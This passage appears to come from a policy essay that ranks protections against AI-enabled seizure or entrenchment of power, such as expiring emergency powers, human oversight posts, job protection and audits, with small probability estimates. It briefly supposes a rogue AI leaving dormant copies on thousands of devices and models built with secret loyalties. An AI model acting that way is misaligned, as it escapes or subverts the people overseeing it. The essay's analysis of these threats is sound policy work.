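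Refusal can matter even if only some people keep their jobs. The important ones include the people who retrain models, control access to data centres and command armed units near the government. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" at AI companies, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. The Act's sponsors are mainly concerned with safety, but such a requirement would also keep people in a position to notice a chief executive building secret loyalties into the next model. Hashim and colleagues describe the bills' main provisions, and none of these would keep people in a similar position in the armed forces.

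Posts like these also need job protection. In October OpenAI fired three employees, one of whom said the company had fired them for prioritising safety over its near-term interests. Whatever the reason for the firings, an engineer who saw them happen might hesitate to object. In government, a president determined to keep power would dismiss the most stubborn officials first, so job protection would have to make their removal slow and public.

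### A ranking

Emergency powers that lapse unless Congress renews them probably matter most. They cost little, and they work in the years when a government still needs people to enforce its control. Suppose a government took control in 2027 under a power that Congress had to renew every year. If the chance of renewal was 80% each time, the power's chance of surviving eight votes, until 2035, would be

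0.8⁸ ≈ 17%

If Congress renewed it 95% of the time, the chance would be about 66%. Surveillance laws after 9/11 were usually closer to the 95% case, so an expiry date works only if someone can show Congress that the danger has passed. Independent evaluators and shared access to the models would therefore deserve priority too, even though neither can end emergency control directly.

Having people in positions where their refusal would matter ranks second, because an expired power ends only if officials stop using it. Requiring several approvals for seizures and exemptions ranks third. This requirement could prevent a takeover altogether, but it would face the most pressure in the first days of a crisis, when delay does the most harm.

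Law-following AI, audits and several military suppliers rank lower for now. Suppose refusals would halve the chance of entrenchment if they stayed in place, but the government had a 60% chance of removing them first. The chance of entrenchment would then be

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

of what it was before, a reduction of only 20%. If outside inspectors cut the chance of removal to 20%, the reduction would double to 40%. Most of the value therefore depends on who approves changes to the models. Defined triggers and a named lead agency come last because officials interpret the triggers and a president can overrule the agency, but both are cheap enough to adopt anyway.

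This ranking depends mostly on how soon machines can do the work of soldiers and police. If they can by the early 2030s, law-following AI and control over its training should move to the top, since expiry dates and people's refusal to carry out orders would soon offer much less protection. The ranking also depends on the kind of crisis. If a rogue AI left dormant copies on thousands of devices, the government could justify renewing emergency powers for years, so the approvals needed for seizures and exemptions would matter more than the expiry date. If the greatest danger were a company's chief executive, audits for secret loyalties would move up, because the government would have a strong reason to order them.
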